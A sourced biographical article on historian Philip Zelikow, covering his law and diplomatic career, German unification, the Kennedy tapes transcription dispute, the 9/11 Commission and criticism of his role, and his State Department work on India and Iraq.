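# Philip Zelikow: historian, 9/11 Commission director and writer on AI security

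## Law, diplomacy and the study of decisions, 1954–2001

Philip Zelikow (born 1954) is an American historian, lawyer and former diplomat. He directed the staff of the bipartisan 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, and is now a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford University. Hoover describes his scholarship as work on critical episodes in world history and on policy design. His interest in policy design brought him into debates about artificial intelligence. In December 2024 he was lead author of a proposal for how the United States and its allies should assess dangerous uses of advanced AI and prepare defenses against them.

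### Training and first posts

Zelikow gives the fullest account of his early career in the Miller Center's *Philip Zelikow Oral History Part I*, an interview from July 2010. He grew up in Houston and spent three years at the University of Houston before moving to the University of Redlands, a small California college that had recruited him for its debate team. He earned his bachelor's degree there, then returned to Houston for law school. In 1978 he published an article on whether a state could constitutionally execute someone for felony murder, a killing during another crime. According to his curriculum vitae, *Philip Zelikow* (2024), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cited the article when the Supreme Court later decided the question.

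After a year (1979–80) as a briefing attorney at Texas's highest criminal court, Zelikow joined a small Houston litigation firm, where he represented criminal defendants and people with civil rights complaints. He worked with the Southern Poverty Law Center on a case between Vietnamese shrimpers on the Gulf Coast and the Ku Klux Klan, which was harassing them. The lawyers revived a nineteenth-century Texas law on paramilitary organizations, and by his account the resulting court order shut the Klan down in the state.

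Zelikow found legal practice confining and took history seminars at night. In 1982 he entered the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University, near Boston. His master's thesis examined law and policy in the British suppression of the Arab revolt in Palestine between 1936 and 1939. He wanted to know how democracies reconcile internal war with democratic values. He also took courses at Harvard, where he studied with the historian Ernest May and with Robert Blackwill, a diplomat who looked for young talent.

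Zelikow taught national security affairs at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, in 1984–85 and joined the foreign service in the summer of 1985. Blackwill, who had just become ambassador to the Vienna talks on reducing conventional (non-nuclear) forces in Central Europe, asked for Zelikow to join him there, a very unusual first posting. The talks had gone on for years without result. Zelikow stayed to help write the mandate for the negotiation that replaced them, which covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals and ended in a treaty. From the end of 1987 he worked in Washington, first in the State Department's crisis center and then on the staff that handled Secretary of State George Shultz's papers and travel.

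### German unification

In 1989 Blackwill took charge of European and Soviet affairs on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, the White House staff that advises the president on foreign and defense policy and coordinates the departments. His first two hires were Zelikow, for European security, and Condoleezza Rice, a Stanford specialist, for the Soviet Union. Nobody asked Zelikow about his politics, which he would have described as independent.

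Germany had consisted of two states since 1949. West Germany belonged to NATO and East Germany to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and the four victors of 1945 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) still held legal rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole. When the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, unification became a practical question. The two states might form a loose confederation, unite as a neutral country, or unite inside NATO with Soviet troops still in the east. Late that month the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, announced a ten-point plan for unity that surprised even his foreign minister. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was furious, and Britain's Margaret Thatcher and France's François Mitterrand wanted to slow Kohl down.

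Zelikow told Deutsche Welle that by the spring of 1989 several officials on the National Security Council staff thought peaceful German unification was possible and urged President George H. W. Bush in writing to put it high on his agenda. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, was uneasy about this advice, but Bush sided with the staff.

Zelikow's work included helping to draft the statement that Bush read at a NATO summit in Brussels on December 4, 1989. According to *German Unification*, a later chapter by Zelikow and Rice, Blackwill and Zelikow wrote the draft before the trip, reworking a paper that Blackwill had originally intended for a joint declaration with Gorbachev. The draft welcomed the possibility of unification. During the trip, Robert Zoellick, counselor to Secretary of State James Baker, suggested adding four principles that two State Department planners had written.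 Under these principles, Germans should determine their own future, and the allies should neither endorse nor exclude any particular form of unity. A united Germany should stay committed to NATO and the European Community, with due regard for the four powers' rights. Change should be peaceful and gradual. On borders, the allies should stand by the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

The edits mattered as much as the principles. An earlier State Department version had required an outcome acceptable to Germany's neighbors, which would have given France, Poland and the Soviet Union close to a veto. The traveling party removed that requirement, along with the phrase "if there is unification."

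Kohl responded that the meeting should adjourn, since nobody could improve on Bush's summary. Italy's prime minister warned that self-determination could get out of hand, and Thatcher asked for time to study the proposal, but the remaining leaders came to support it one after another. Four days later, the European Community endorsed German unity in similar terms at its own summit. Zelikow and Rice argue that Bush's public stance kept the doubters from objecting openly, and that Thatcher and Mitterrand could not build a coalition against Kohl by complaining in private. Germany united in October 1990 as a full member of NATO, and the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its forces.

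Zelikow was a drafter and an advocate, and his text went through more senior officials before Bush read it. The Belfer Center's *Diplomatic Lessons from the Fall of the Berlin Wall* records that Zoellick was the lead American negotiator in "Two Plus Four," the talks between the two German states and the four powers that settled the terms of unification. Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, gave the main credit to the president, saying in the Miller Center's *Interview with Robert M. Gates* (2000) that "it was really Bush who pushed it." Zelikow recalls it the same way.

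*Germany Unified and Europe Transformed* came out of Zelikow's doctorate. He had left Fletcher without finishing his dissertation, and when Harvard hired him in 1991 he dropped the old topic and wrote about German unification. Harvard University Press had already accepted the manuscript when he asked Rice to help improve it. She could read the Russian sources in the original and added more of them. The book appeared under both names in 1995.

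Their later chapter sets out the method behind this kind of history more formally than most historians would. Zelikow and Rice first specify the outcomes to be explained: that the two states united before the end of 1990, that East Germany dissolved into the West German constitutional order, that the whole country joined NATO, and that Soviet troops left while Western troops stayed. They then count something as a cause only if at least one of those outcomes would have been materially different without it, its absence was a genuine possibility, and earlier causes had not already settled it. Thirteen causes pass, including East Germany's decision not to shoot protesters, the unplanned opening of the Wall, and Kohl's choice, with American encouragement, to destabilize the East German government. They write that in making this last choice, Kohl and Bush "were adding judicious splashes of gasoline"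 to a fire that others wanted to put out.

The second test excludes the slow weakening of Soviet power, which could hardly have been absent in 1989, and leaves mostly decisions on the list. The thirteen causes therefore cannot show that choices mattered more than large historical forces, because the method rules those forces out from the start. Zelikow and Rice concede that such forces shaped the setting but argue that many outcomes were still possible within it. Both of them worked for one of the governments whose choices made the list, but they also drew on Soviet records of conversations, German memoirs, and interviews in Moscow, Bonn and Washington, so the story does not rest on American memories alone. They returned to the period in *To Build a Better World* (2019), a broader book about the choices that ended the Cold War and shaped what followed.

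Zelikow spent the rest of his time at the White House on the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he worked on holding the allies together. By his account, this meant managing three coalitions with different members and timetables: one to pass a United Nations resolution, one to field an army and one to pay for it. Most Democrats in Congress still voted against the war, which led him to become a Republican. In 1992 he was a principal drafter of the party's platform on foreign policy.

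### Harvard, Virginia and the Kennedy tapes

Zelikow taught public policy at Harvard from 1991 to 1998. He worked with Graham Allison, Ashton Carter and others on the problem of nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. In a 1998 article, he, Carter and John Deutch warned of catastrophic terrorism. He came to think that universities were bad at teaching policy work. He told the Miller Center that people learn it as medieval craftsmen learned a trade, by apprenticeship to someone good.

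In 1998 he moved to the University of Virginia as professor of history and director of its Miller Center, which studies the American presidency. He ran the center until 2005 and stayed out of party politics while there so that it would not seem partisan. Its largest scholarly project was transcribing and annotating the secret recordings that Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon had made of their own meetings and telephone calls.

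That project grew from *The Kennedy Tapes*, May and Zelikow's 1997 book of transcripts from the Cuban missile crisis. Zelikow and May (2001) recount in *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy* that in the summer of 1962 Kennedy asked a Secret Service agent to conceal recording devices in the Cabinet Room, the Oval Office and a study in the White House residence. The machines were therefore in place that October, when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba and Kennedy met for nearly two weeks with a group of advisers, known as the ExComm, to decide how to respond. Until the book appeared, most readers knew the debates from memoirs participants had written knowing how the crisis ended. The transcripts show people changing their minds. They also show Kennedy, on October 27, repeatedly returning to the idea of trading American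 missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, against the advice of most of his advisers in the room. His aides' early accounts had obscured how willing he was to make that trade.

Sheldon Stern, historian at the Kennedy Library for twenty-three years, thought the transcripts in *The Kennedy Tapes* were inaccurate. He had planned to name a book of his own after Kennedy's phrase for nuclear war, "the final failure," but the published transcript had "the prime failure." Stern recalled on the History News Network that he first assumed the editors were right because they had better equipment, then listened again and found that they were wrong. He went through the rest of the tape and took his findings to the *Atlantic Monthly*, where his review of the book (Stern 2000) also described how poor the sound was. According to an account of the dispute on the History News Network, he counted 22 errors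 or omissions and concluded that the book "cannot be relied upon as an accurate historical document."

May and Zelikow answered that they were "wryly gratified" Stern had found only seventeen mistakes in more than 200,000 words. In a later reply on the History News Network, *Presidential Tapes and Transcripts*, the editors defended the 1997 book as pioneering work but conceded that four conversations from October 26 and 27 still contained transcription errors in the new, fuller edition of 2001. The recordings program's director wrote on the same site that the program had since adopted better audio software and more rounds of review. Stern complained there that four different "authoritative" versions were in circulation and that an online list of corrections, which Zelikow had promised in 2003, did not exist.

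The error rate is a weaker defense than it sounds, because the admitted mistakes are in the pages on October 26 and 27, the most dangerous days of the crisis, which historians are especially likely to quote. A better defense is that the Miller Center, as it reported on the History News Network, put the sound files online, so anyone who doubts a line can listen to it. A careful reader should probably do that when an argument depends on a single phrase.

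### Three models of a decision

*Essence of Decision*, which Allison first published in 1971, uses the missile crisis to examine how to explain a government's actions. Allison and Zelikow rewrote it for a second edition in 1999, drawing on the tapes and newly available Soviet material. The book offers three models for explaining such actions, and Kennedy's choice of a naval blockade is a good puzzle to try them on. When he learned of the missiles on October 16, he and most of his advisers leaned toward bombing them. Six days later he announced a blockade, which could stop further shipments but could not remove the missiles already on the island.

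The rational actor model treats a state as one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. Doing nothing would have left the Soviet missiles in Cuba and shaken allies' confidence. Bombing would have killed Soviet soldiers and invited retaliation, perhaps against West Berlin. Kennedy's blockade showed resolve in waters where the US Navy was far stronger, and it left the next dangerous move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. This explanation is persuasive, but perhaps too easily, because an analyst could have made nearly as neat a case for bombing if Kennedy had chosen that instead.

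In the organizational behavior model, leaders choose among options that large organizations have already prepared from their routines and existing plans. Some of the civilians imagined a small, "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force's plans called for hundreds of sorties against a much longer list of targets, and on October 21 its tactical commander told Kennedy that even then he could not promise to destroy every missile. The small strike was not really an available option, but the Navy knew how to carry out a blockade.

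In the governmental politics model, the decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, stakes and amounts of influence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an attack. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, pressed for a blockade, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, moved toward it. The blockade won partly because its supporters could offer it as a first step, with an air strike to follow if Khrushchev did not back down, and advocates of bombing could accept that plan.

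Allison and Zelikow present the models as complementary, and for the blockade that seems right. The first explains why a blockade made sense, the second why its main rival looked worse by the end of the week than at the start, and the third how a divided group arrived at the decision. But the models require different evidence. An analyst can apply the rational actor model using public statements and a map, while the bargaining model requires a record of who said what, to whom and on which day. That is why the tapes mattered so much to the new edition. It is also why Stern's complaint bears on the theory, since a line attributed to the wrong speaker could put an official in the wrong camp, though a misheard adjective would do little harm.

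### The Carter–Ford commission

The presidential election of 2000 came down to a few hundred votes in Florida and ended when the Supreme Court stopped the recount. In January 2001 a group of former officials set up a private commission to propose improvements to how the country ran elections. Former presidents Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, and Gerald Ford, a Republican, chaired it. Foundations paid for it, and the Miller Center housed it. Zelikow was the executive director, and it was the first national commission he had run. He organized the hearings, hired a small staff and drafted the report.

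Zelikow told the Miller Center that he looked first for a political bargain both parties could accept, as he did not believe good writing alone would make the report succeed. Republicans worried about fraud, while Democrats worried about local officials turning away eligible voters. Provisional ballots addressed both concerns. A voter whose name is missing from the rolls can cast one, and officials count it only after confirming that the voter was eligible. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the commission, was one of the idea's strongest advocates, although by Zelikow's account he had just lost his Senate seat in Washington State because of such ballots.

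Zelikow previewed the recommendations with the Bush White House and with leaders of both parties in Congress before the report was final. Carter took the commissioners through the draft line by line in an eleven-hour meeting and got them all to agree. Some Democrats in Congress then attacked the report at a private briefing, and a few Democratic commissioners dissented from parts of it, though the majority still supported it. The commission published the report in August 2001.

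Congress passed the Help America Vote Act the following year. The law gave states billions of dollars to modernize their elections and required provisional ballots nationwide, though on narrower terms than the commission had wanted. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Philip D. Zelikow*, an official biography, the commission "led to" the act. That is partly fair, since the law reflects the commission's ideas. But the disputed 2000 vote in Florida had put election reform on the agenda before the commission existed, and Zelikow himself gives much of the credit to Representatives Steny Hoyer, a Democrat, and Roy Blunt, a Republican.

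By Zelikow's own account, getting a bipartisan result on such a bitter subject made him an appealing candidate to some of the people looking for a director for the 9/11 Commission. Gorton also became a member of that commission.

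## The 9/11 Commission and the dispute over its director

### Warnings in 1998 and 2002

Zelikow had written about terrorism before he joined the 9/11 Commission. In 1997 and 1998 he was project director of the Catastrophic Terrorism Study Group, a nine-month collaboration of academics and former officials. Its chairs were Ashton Carter, a former assistant secretary of defense, and John Deutch, a former director of central intelligence. Its members included Jamie Gorelick, later one of the ten 9/11 commissioners. In *Plan for Meeting on January 28*, Zelikow (1998) reminded the group that it would concentrate on policy responses and leave the threat itself aside. He was the principal drafter of the group's report, which he, Carter and Deutch shortened into an article for *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 1998.

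*Catastrophic Terrorism* (Carter, Deutch and Zelikow, 1998) warned that terrorists might get nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or attack through computers, and kill thousands or tens of thousands of people. It said such an attack would "divide our past and future into a before and after." It also said the government might respond with wider surveillance, detention of suspects and deadly force, and that Americans would judge their leaders negligent for not having acted sooner. Much of this happened after September 2001, although the hijackers used knives and airliners instead of the weapons the article described. The article mentions hijacking only as a precedent in international law.

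Foreign intelligence agencies look for threats before they appear, while the police generally wait for evidence of a crime, and the law kept intelligence agencies from seeing much of what the police learned. To close this gap, Carter and his coauthors proposed a National Terrorism Intelligence Center with access to both kinds of information and no power to arrest anyone. They would have housed it at the FBI, under a committee chaired by the director of central intelligence. They also proposed two military planning offices for attacks too large for the FBI to handle, a council to coordinate equipment purchases, and two nonprofit institutes, one for computer security and one for risk analysis.

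A critic in The New York Review of Books in February 1999 compared the article to Chicken Little. The critic objected that nobody could measure the real odds of such an attack, that open-ended spending on it would take money from health and education, and that the new center would see domestic information the Constitution protected. The complaint about odds was fair, because the article gives no probabilities or cost estimates, and one terrible attack three years later doesn't provide them. But the article's case for closing the gap between foreign and domestic agencies has held up best, and it never depended much on the odds.

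In 2002 Zelikow returned to this gap as executive director of a Markle Foundation task force on national security and information technology. *Protecting America's Freedom in the Information Age*, whose main report he drafted, noted that the administration had asked for $38 billion for homeland security and only $200 million of it for integrating information. The task force wanted a network connecting federal, state and local officials with private firms, and warned against one central database in Washington. Analysts would check a name against a dozen watch lists without merging the lists, and would follow privacy guidelines from the president.

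Zelikow's group had also changed its mind about the FBI. The Markle Foundation (2002) said the new Department of Homeland Security should take the lead on domestic information, because people who can make arrests should not also gather all kinds of data from local officials and businesses. Its boldest claim was that inexpensive data checks "should have been able to prevent the 9/11 attacks." The commission Zelikow joined three months later ended up more doubtful about this.

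### Running the investigation

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, under heavy pressure from the victims' families. President George W. Bush first named Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as its chairman. Kissinger withdrew within weeks because he would not disclose his consulting firm's clients. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, replaced him, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, became vice chair. The law gave each party five seats and put the deadline in a presidential election year. Kean thought the commission was "set up to fail," according to Ernest May's *When Government Writes History* in The New Republic.

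The 9/11 Commission (2003) announced Zelikow's appointment as executive director on January 27. In *Shenon-Zelikow Correspondence about the 9/11 Commission*, Zelikow (2008) told the *New York Times* reporter Philip Shenon that he had asked for terms under which the commissioners would share one nonpartisan staff and he, Kean and Hamilton would all have to agree on hiring or firing anyone. He thought separate staffs for each commissioner would have meant ten directors with ten agendas. He also told the staff to pass commissioners' telephone calls to the "front office," the small group of senior managers around him. Gorelick told Shenon that she protested and had the order reversed, while Zelikow remembered a workable balance.

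Having one staff probably helped make it possible for the commission to issue a single report. It also gave Zelikow a good deal of control over what reached the commissioners, which is why people cared so much about who he was.

Zelikow recruited May, his coauthor on the Kennedy tapes, as senior adviser. The Associated Press' *9/11 Panel Includes Historians, Analysts* described the first 53 staff members, including former prosecutors, intelligence analysts and Kevin Shaeffer, a Navy lieutenant who was burned over 42 percent of his body at the Pentagon. By March 2004 the staff had grown to nearly 80, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About the 9-11 Commission*, and the budget had risen from $3 million to $15 million. The staff worked in teams divided by subject, including al Qaeda and the plot, intelligence, counterterrorism policy, terrorist finance, borders,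 aviation and the emergency response.

Around January 2003 Zelikow met Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and asked for full access to people and papers, including National Security Council records and the President's Daily Brief, the secret intelligence summary the president receives each morning. He cited the Warren Commission on Kennedy's assassination, which lost credibility because it had never seen the CIA's files on its operations against Castro. Gonzales offered the more limited access that an earlier congressional inquiry had received, and Zelikow said he would not serve on those terms. Kean and Hamilton wrote that Gonzales found Zelikow too aggressive and afterwards dealt only with the two of them.

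The commission got most of what it wanted. A four-person team read the daily briefs the commission had asked for and reported on them to the other members, and the commission subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Defense Department and New York City. "We've gotten everything we've asked for, but always after a lot of resistance," commissioner Slade Gorton said, according to ABC 17 News' *September 11 Commission Fast Facts*. In all, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Preface*, the commission reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents, interviewed more than 1,200 people in ten countries, and heard 160 witnesses over 19 days of public hearings.

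The commission's evidence had one large gap, because it never questioned the captured al Qaeda members who had planned the attacks and relied instead on CIA reports of their interrogations. NBC News found in 2008 that more than a quarter of the report's footnotes cited such interrogations, and Zelikow agreed that "quite a bit, if not most" of the story of the plot came from them. In 2005 the CIA destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations. The commission had never seen the tapes or known that they existed. The agency said that the staff hadn't specifically asked for tapes, but Zelikow reviewed the correspondence and concluded that the commission had made repeated, detailed requests for information about the interrogations.

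*Why the 9-11 Commission Succeeded* (May 2005) describes May's job as helping to produce the historical narrative. Kean and Hamilton wrote that they did not aim to assign individual blame. Zelikow put the rule slightly differently, saying the report should lay out what people did with the information they had and let readers decide who was culpable. He told the staff to treat the Clinton and Bush administrations as though both had held office fifty years ago. This historian's approach helped the ten politicians on the commission agree. But the Bush administration was still in office and running for re-election, so it had more to gain from a report without verdicts.

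All ten commissioners signed the report, which came out on July 22, 2004.

### The diagnosis

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, the eleventh chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, sorts the government's failures into four kinds: imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

The commissioners used "imagination" to mean a sense of the threat's scale. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 2001, and officials disagreed about whether it was an unusually nasty version of an old problem or something new. Nobody made them debate the question openly. The intelligence agencies produced no national estimate on terrorism after 1997, and that year's estimate mentioned Osama bin Laden in only three sentences and didn't mention al Qaeda. Even Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator and the official who raised the subject most persistently, asked Condoleezza Rice a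 week before the attacks to imagine "hundreds" of dead.

The policy failure followed from this. Presidents Clinton and Bush had few options between firing cruise missiles and invading Afghanistan, and officials in both administrations thought an invasion practically inconceivable. The United States warned the Taliban, Afghanistan's rulers, four times that it would hold them responsible for bin Laden's attacks, with no visible effect. As for capabilities, the government was using institutions from the end of the Cold War. Air defense crews prepared for threats from abroad, including hijacked planes, but not for planes hijacked inside the country. The FBI had no good way to connect what its field agents knew to national priorities.

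The management failure is clearest in the case of Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two future hijackers. In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database, but nobody asked it to. The men flew on to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them. The agency did not put them on a watch list or tell the FBI that Mihdhar held an American visa, and on January 15 they landed in Los Angeles. Managers at headquarters hardly knew that the tracking had failed.

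Zelikow's 2002 task force had used the same two men to show what simple data checks could do. The 9/11 Commission, which had access to classified files, thought it unlikely that a watch list alone would have stopped the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Patient surveillance of the two might have led investigators further, if the FBI had been capable of it at the time.

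The chapter's most original passage is about how to make imagination routine. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence spent decades developing methods for anticipating a surprise attack, mainly a Soviet one. The commissioners reduced these methods to four steps. Analysts think through how an enemy might attack, identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs where they can, and build defenses against the worst cases, or at least something that gives earlier warning.

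They then applied the steps to aircraft. If analysts at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had planned a suicide hijacking from al Qaeda's side, they would soon have noticed that the scarcest resource was a man willing to die who could fly a large jet. They could then have watched for suspected extremists taking flight lessons or shopping for simulators, and collectors could have asked the FBI for any such reports. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona wrote about suspicious flight students, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behavior had worried people at a flight school. The CIA's director heard about Moussaoui under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but no one had told the intelligence agencies to look for this. The last step would have been to strengthen cockpit doors and give crews new instructions.

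People had thought of this kind of attack before it happened. In August 1999, FAA analysts listed a suicide hijacking as a possibility but judged it unlikely, because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. The work that should follow such an idea was missing. The commissioners wrote that the old methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried."

It is unclear how much these steps would have helped. The commissioners demonstrated the method on the one scenario they knew had come true. In 1999 analysts would have had to apply it to truck bombs, boats, germs and many other threats, each with its own signs and false alarms. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings. The second step partly answers his objection, because it replaces a vague worry with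 a short list of things an agent can report, but the chapter doesn't estimate how long the combined list would have been. Still, this kind of thinking takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, and the commissioners claimed only that nobody had done it, which they could document.

Paul Pillar, a senior CIA analyst, thought that the staff had been settling scores. The chapter quotes him calling it a mistake, months before the attacks, to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" terrorism. He was answering alarms that included Zelikow's own article. Pillar later charged that the staff had wanted a new national intelligence director from the start and had shaped its findings to support one. Zelikow replied that the reform rested on other findings, and that neither he nor May nor his deputy, Christopher Kojm, had begun as an advocate of it. He seems to be right on the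 last point, since his 2002 report had not proposed such a director. The quotation is more awkward for him, because he admitted "a personal interest" in the old argument and was in charge of the staff that wrote its history.

### What Congress enacted

The commission made 41 recommendations in two chapters. The longer chapter covered strategies for attacking terrorists and their sanctuaries, preventing the growth of Islamist terrorism, and protecting the country. The shorter chapter, on organization, had more effect. It called for a national intelligence director with real authority over the agencies' budgets and senior appointments, a National Counterterrorism Center to pool analysis and plan joint operations, wider sharing of information, and stronger intelligence committees in Congress.

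Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. The act created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, required a government-wide system for sharing information on terrorism, and set up a civil liberties board. Congress gave the director weaker powers than the commissioners had wanted, after the Pentagon's supporters in the House held out for language protecting the authority of existing departments. Congress also left its own committees much as they were. In 2007 Zelikow called the record of the director's office and the center "mixed" so far and said reform on this scale needed several years.

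The center closely resembles the one Zelikow had proposed in 1998, although he described it as a product of the investigation, first conceived in 2004. Both accounts can be true. The 1998 proposal already included bringing foreign and domestic information together, but the new center reported to the intelligence director instead of sitting inside the FBI, and its job of planning operations across agencies came out of cases like Mihdhar's. The Markle Foundation's *National Security* also credits the foundation's task force with informing the report and the law. That is hard to dispute, since Zelikow had drafted the task force's first report and then directed the commission's staff.

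### The conflict-of-interest charge

Zelikow had worked with Rice in the first Bush White House and written a book with her. By 2003 she was national security adviser and a central figure in the inquiry. Their connection was public. Roll Call's *The Doctor Is In* (2003) mentioned their joint work the day after his appointment, and the commission listed the book in his official biography. He had also sat on the president's intelligence advisory board. Others on the commission had ties too. Gorelick had been deputy attorney general under Clinton, and several staff members came from agencies under investigation. Zelikow said that after his appointment he cut off contact with Rice, except for one conversation about help from foreign governments.

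His work on the presidential transition of 2000–01 was a more serious problem, because it involved him in events the commission was investigating. He had helped with the handover of the National Security Council staff and witnessed early exchanges between Clarke and Rice's team. Whether Rice took Clarke's warnings seriously enough became one of the most bitterly disputed questions of the inquiry. Zelikow recused himself from the inquiry's work on the transition, and on October 8, 2003 he gave the commission's lawyers a sworn interview and his own documents from the period.

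The Family Steering Committee, a group of victims' relatives who had campaigned for the investigation, called for Zelikow's recusal in *FSC Requests Staff Director Zelikow's Recusal* (2003). It also asked that only Kean, Hamilton or Kojm negotiate with the White House over documents. In a statement in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *9-11 Commission*, Andrew Rice, whose brother died at the World Trade Center, called Zelikow's appointment the "most striking example" of a badly designed commission. The Family Steering Committee demanded Zelikow's resignation in March 2004. Kean and Hamilton kept him and defended his impartiality, then and later.

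Accounts differ on how the recusal came about. Shenon heard that Daniel Marcus, the commission's general counsel, and some commissioners had wanted Zelikow recused from everything involving the National Security Council, and that the narrower recusal was a compromise. Zelikow could not remember who first suggested the recusal, but said that the wider demand came later and would have forced him out, which is surely correct. The recusal dealt with his having been a witness but not with his friendship with Rice, since he continued to supervise the account of her next eight months in office.

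Critics also cited the National Security Strategy of September 2002, in which the Bush administration said it might strike enemies before a threat had fully formed. Six months later the United States invaded Iraq. The journalist James Mann reported that Rice had rejected a State Department draft as too timid and given the writing to Zelikow. Brown Alumni Magazine's *Critic's Corner* (2008) calls him the author of a paper justifying preemptive war. The legal scholar Victor Kattan gives a different account, in which Zelikow objected to the language on preemption and other people wrote it. Zelikow was therefore a main drafter of the strategy but, on Kattan's account, not of its most famous idea. Who wrote that passage hardly affects the conflict of interest, because Zelikow had done important confidential work for Rice four months before he began to investigate her.

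Shenon put all this together in *The Commission* (2008). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inside the 9/11 Commission*, his thesis was that staff investigators believed Zelikow had repeatedly tried to minimize the administration's failures, which helped Bush win re-election. Shenon reported that Zelikow had at least four private conversations with Bush's political adviser, Karl Rove, and frequently called White House telephone numbers. He also reported that Zelikow's assistant was told to stop logging his calls, an instruction Marcus overruled.

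Zelikow had answered Shenon's questions in writing and published the exchange when the book appeared. He recalled a brief phone conversation with Rove, probably in 2003, about preparations for a presidential library, and said they had not discussed the commission. The calls to the White House prove little by themselves, since negotiating with its lawyers was part of his job. The number of contacts with Rove and the order about the log are harder to explain, though phone records can't show what anyone said.

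Shenon also described an argument over Iraq. In his account, Zelikow tried to change a staff paper to say that al Qaeda had repeatedly sought contact with Saddam Hussein's government, and dropped the change when the staff refused. The White House still did not welcome the published finding, which was that the commission had seen no evidence that contacts between the two had ever become a working partnership. The conservative columnist William Safire attacked an early version of this conclusion under the headline "The Zelikow Report."

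A third episode concerns a meeting on July 10, 2001, at which George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, warned Rice about al Qaeda. The commission's report did not mention the meeting, and when Bob Woodward described it in a 2006 book, the omission looked like an attempt to protect Rice. Zelikow said that the report contained the substance of the warnings, that some of Woodward's details were wrong, and that nothing in Tenet's sworn testimony to the commission suggested Rice had brushed him off. He and former colleagues wrote a summary with quotations from the interviews. Tenet objected to its release and the White House refused permission, so readers could not check Zelikow's account against it.

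The commissioners jointly rejected Shenon's criticism in February 2008 and said that the proper test was the quality of the report. Kojm, Marcus and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Statement in Defense of Philip Zelikow* that commissioners had reviewed every word of every draft and that any claim of political skew was "utterly without merit." All eight people listed as team leaders on the commission's staff signed the statement, including Michael Hurley, who had once worked with Clarke. The signers were also defending their own work, and they chose not to answer Shenon's book point by point. Clarke praised the book. But it is difficult to see how a director could have distorted the findings without at least one of the eight team leaders noticing.

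The remaining question is emphasis, which an editor's friendships can affect without any dishonesty. For example, the report prints the text of the famous August 6, 2001, briefing, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US." But chapter 11 puts its title last in a list of nine briefings going back to 1998, which makes it look much less alarming. Either a fair-minded historian or a friend of Rice's might well have arranged the list that way.

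Comparing successive drafts with the staff's notes could narrow this down, but many of those papers have been slow to become public. After a first release in January 2009, the National Archives' *The 9/11 Commission Records* listed about 160 of some 570 cubic feet of paper as public. Researchers cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to request the rest because the commission belonged to the legislative branch.

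## State Department, intelligence boards and the Covid Crisis Group

Condoleezza Rice became secretary of state in January 2005, and Zelikow served as her counselor of the department from February 2005 until the start of 2007. The counselor is a senior adviser with no fixed duties, and Rice's predecessor, Colin Powell, had left the job unused. Zelikow recalled in an October 2010 interview, the Miller Center's *Philip Zelikow Oral History Part II*, that nobody had decided what he would do, so he wrote his own job description and Rice approved it. He became her deputy on intelligence, terrorism and homeland security, and also worked on difficult problems that other officials managed day to day, chiefly Iraq, India and North Korea.

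Zelikow helped change American policy on India within months. American companies could sell nuclear reactors to China but not to India, which had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 2005 Zelikow drafted a memo from Rice to President Bush that argued for ending this exclusion as part of a closer partnership with India. Some National Security Council staff objected, and the exception did set an awkward precedent. Zelikow answered that North Korea and Iran did not base their decisions about building weapons on such precedents. The United States and India announced a nuclear agreement that July, and the countries that export nuclear technology approved it in 2008. He gives Rice most of the credit for seeing it through.

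### "Clear, hold, and build"

Zelikow spent more time on Iraq than on any other issue. He went there about a dozen times, first in February 2005 with a small team that included General Raymond Odierno. He drafted the team's report to Rice, in which he called Iraq a failed state. That month he also told her that the country was at a "tipping point." In a *Frontline* interview in February 2007, Zelikow said he had been wrong about the timing, because the insurgents and the government held each other in check throughout 2005 and the country deteriorated in 2006.

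After a longer trip, he wrote to Rice on September 26, 2005 that the United States seemed to be doing just enough to get by, and that no one was confident even of that. He wanted a strategy that people could remember, and "clear, hold and build" came from this effort. Rice (2005), in *Iraq and U.S. Policy*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in October that American and Iraqi forces would clear areas of insurgents, hold them securely and build lasting national institutions. Zelikow had seen something similar in Tal Afar, a northern city where Colonel H. R. McMaster had concentrated many soldiers in a small area. He warned that other places would need a different version, because the conflict in Iraq was roughly six wars with different combatants.

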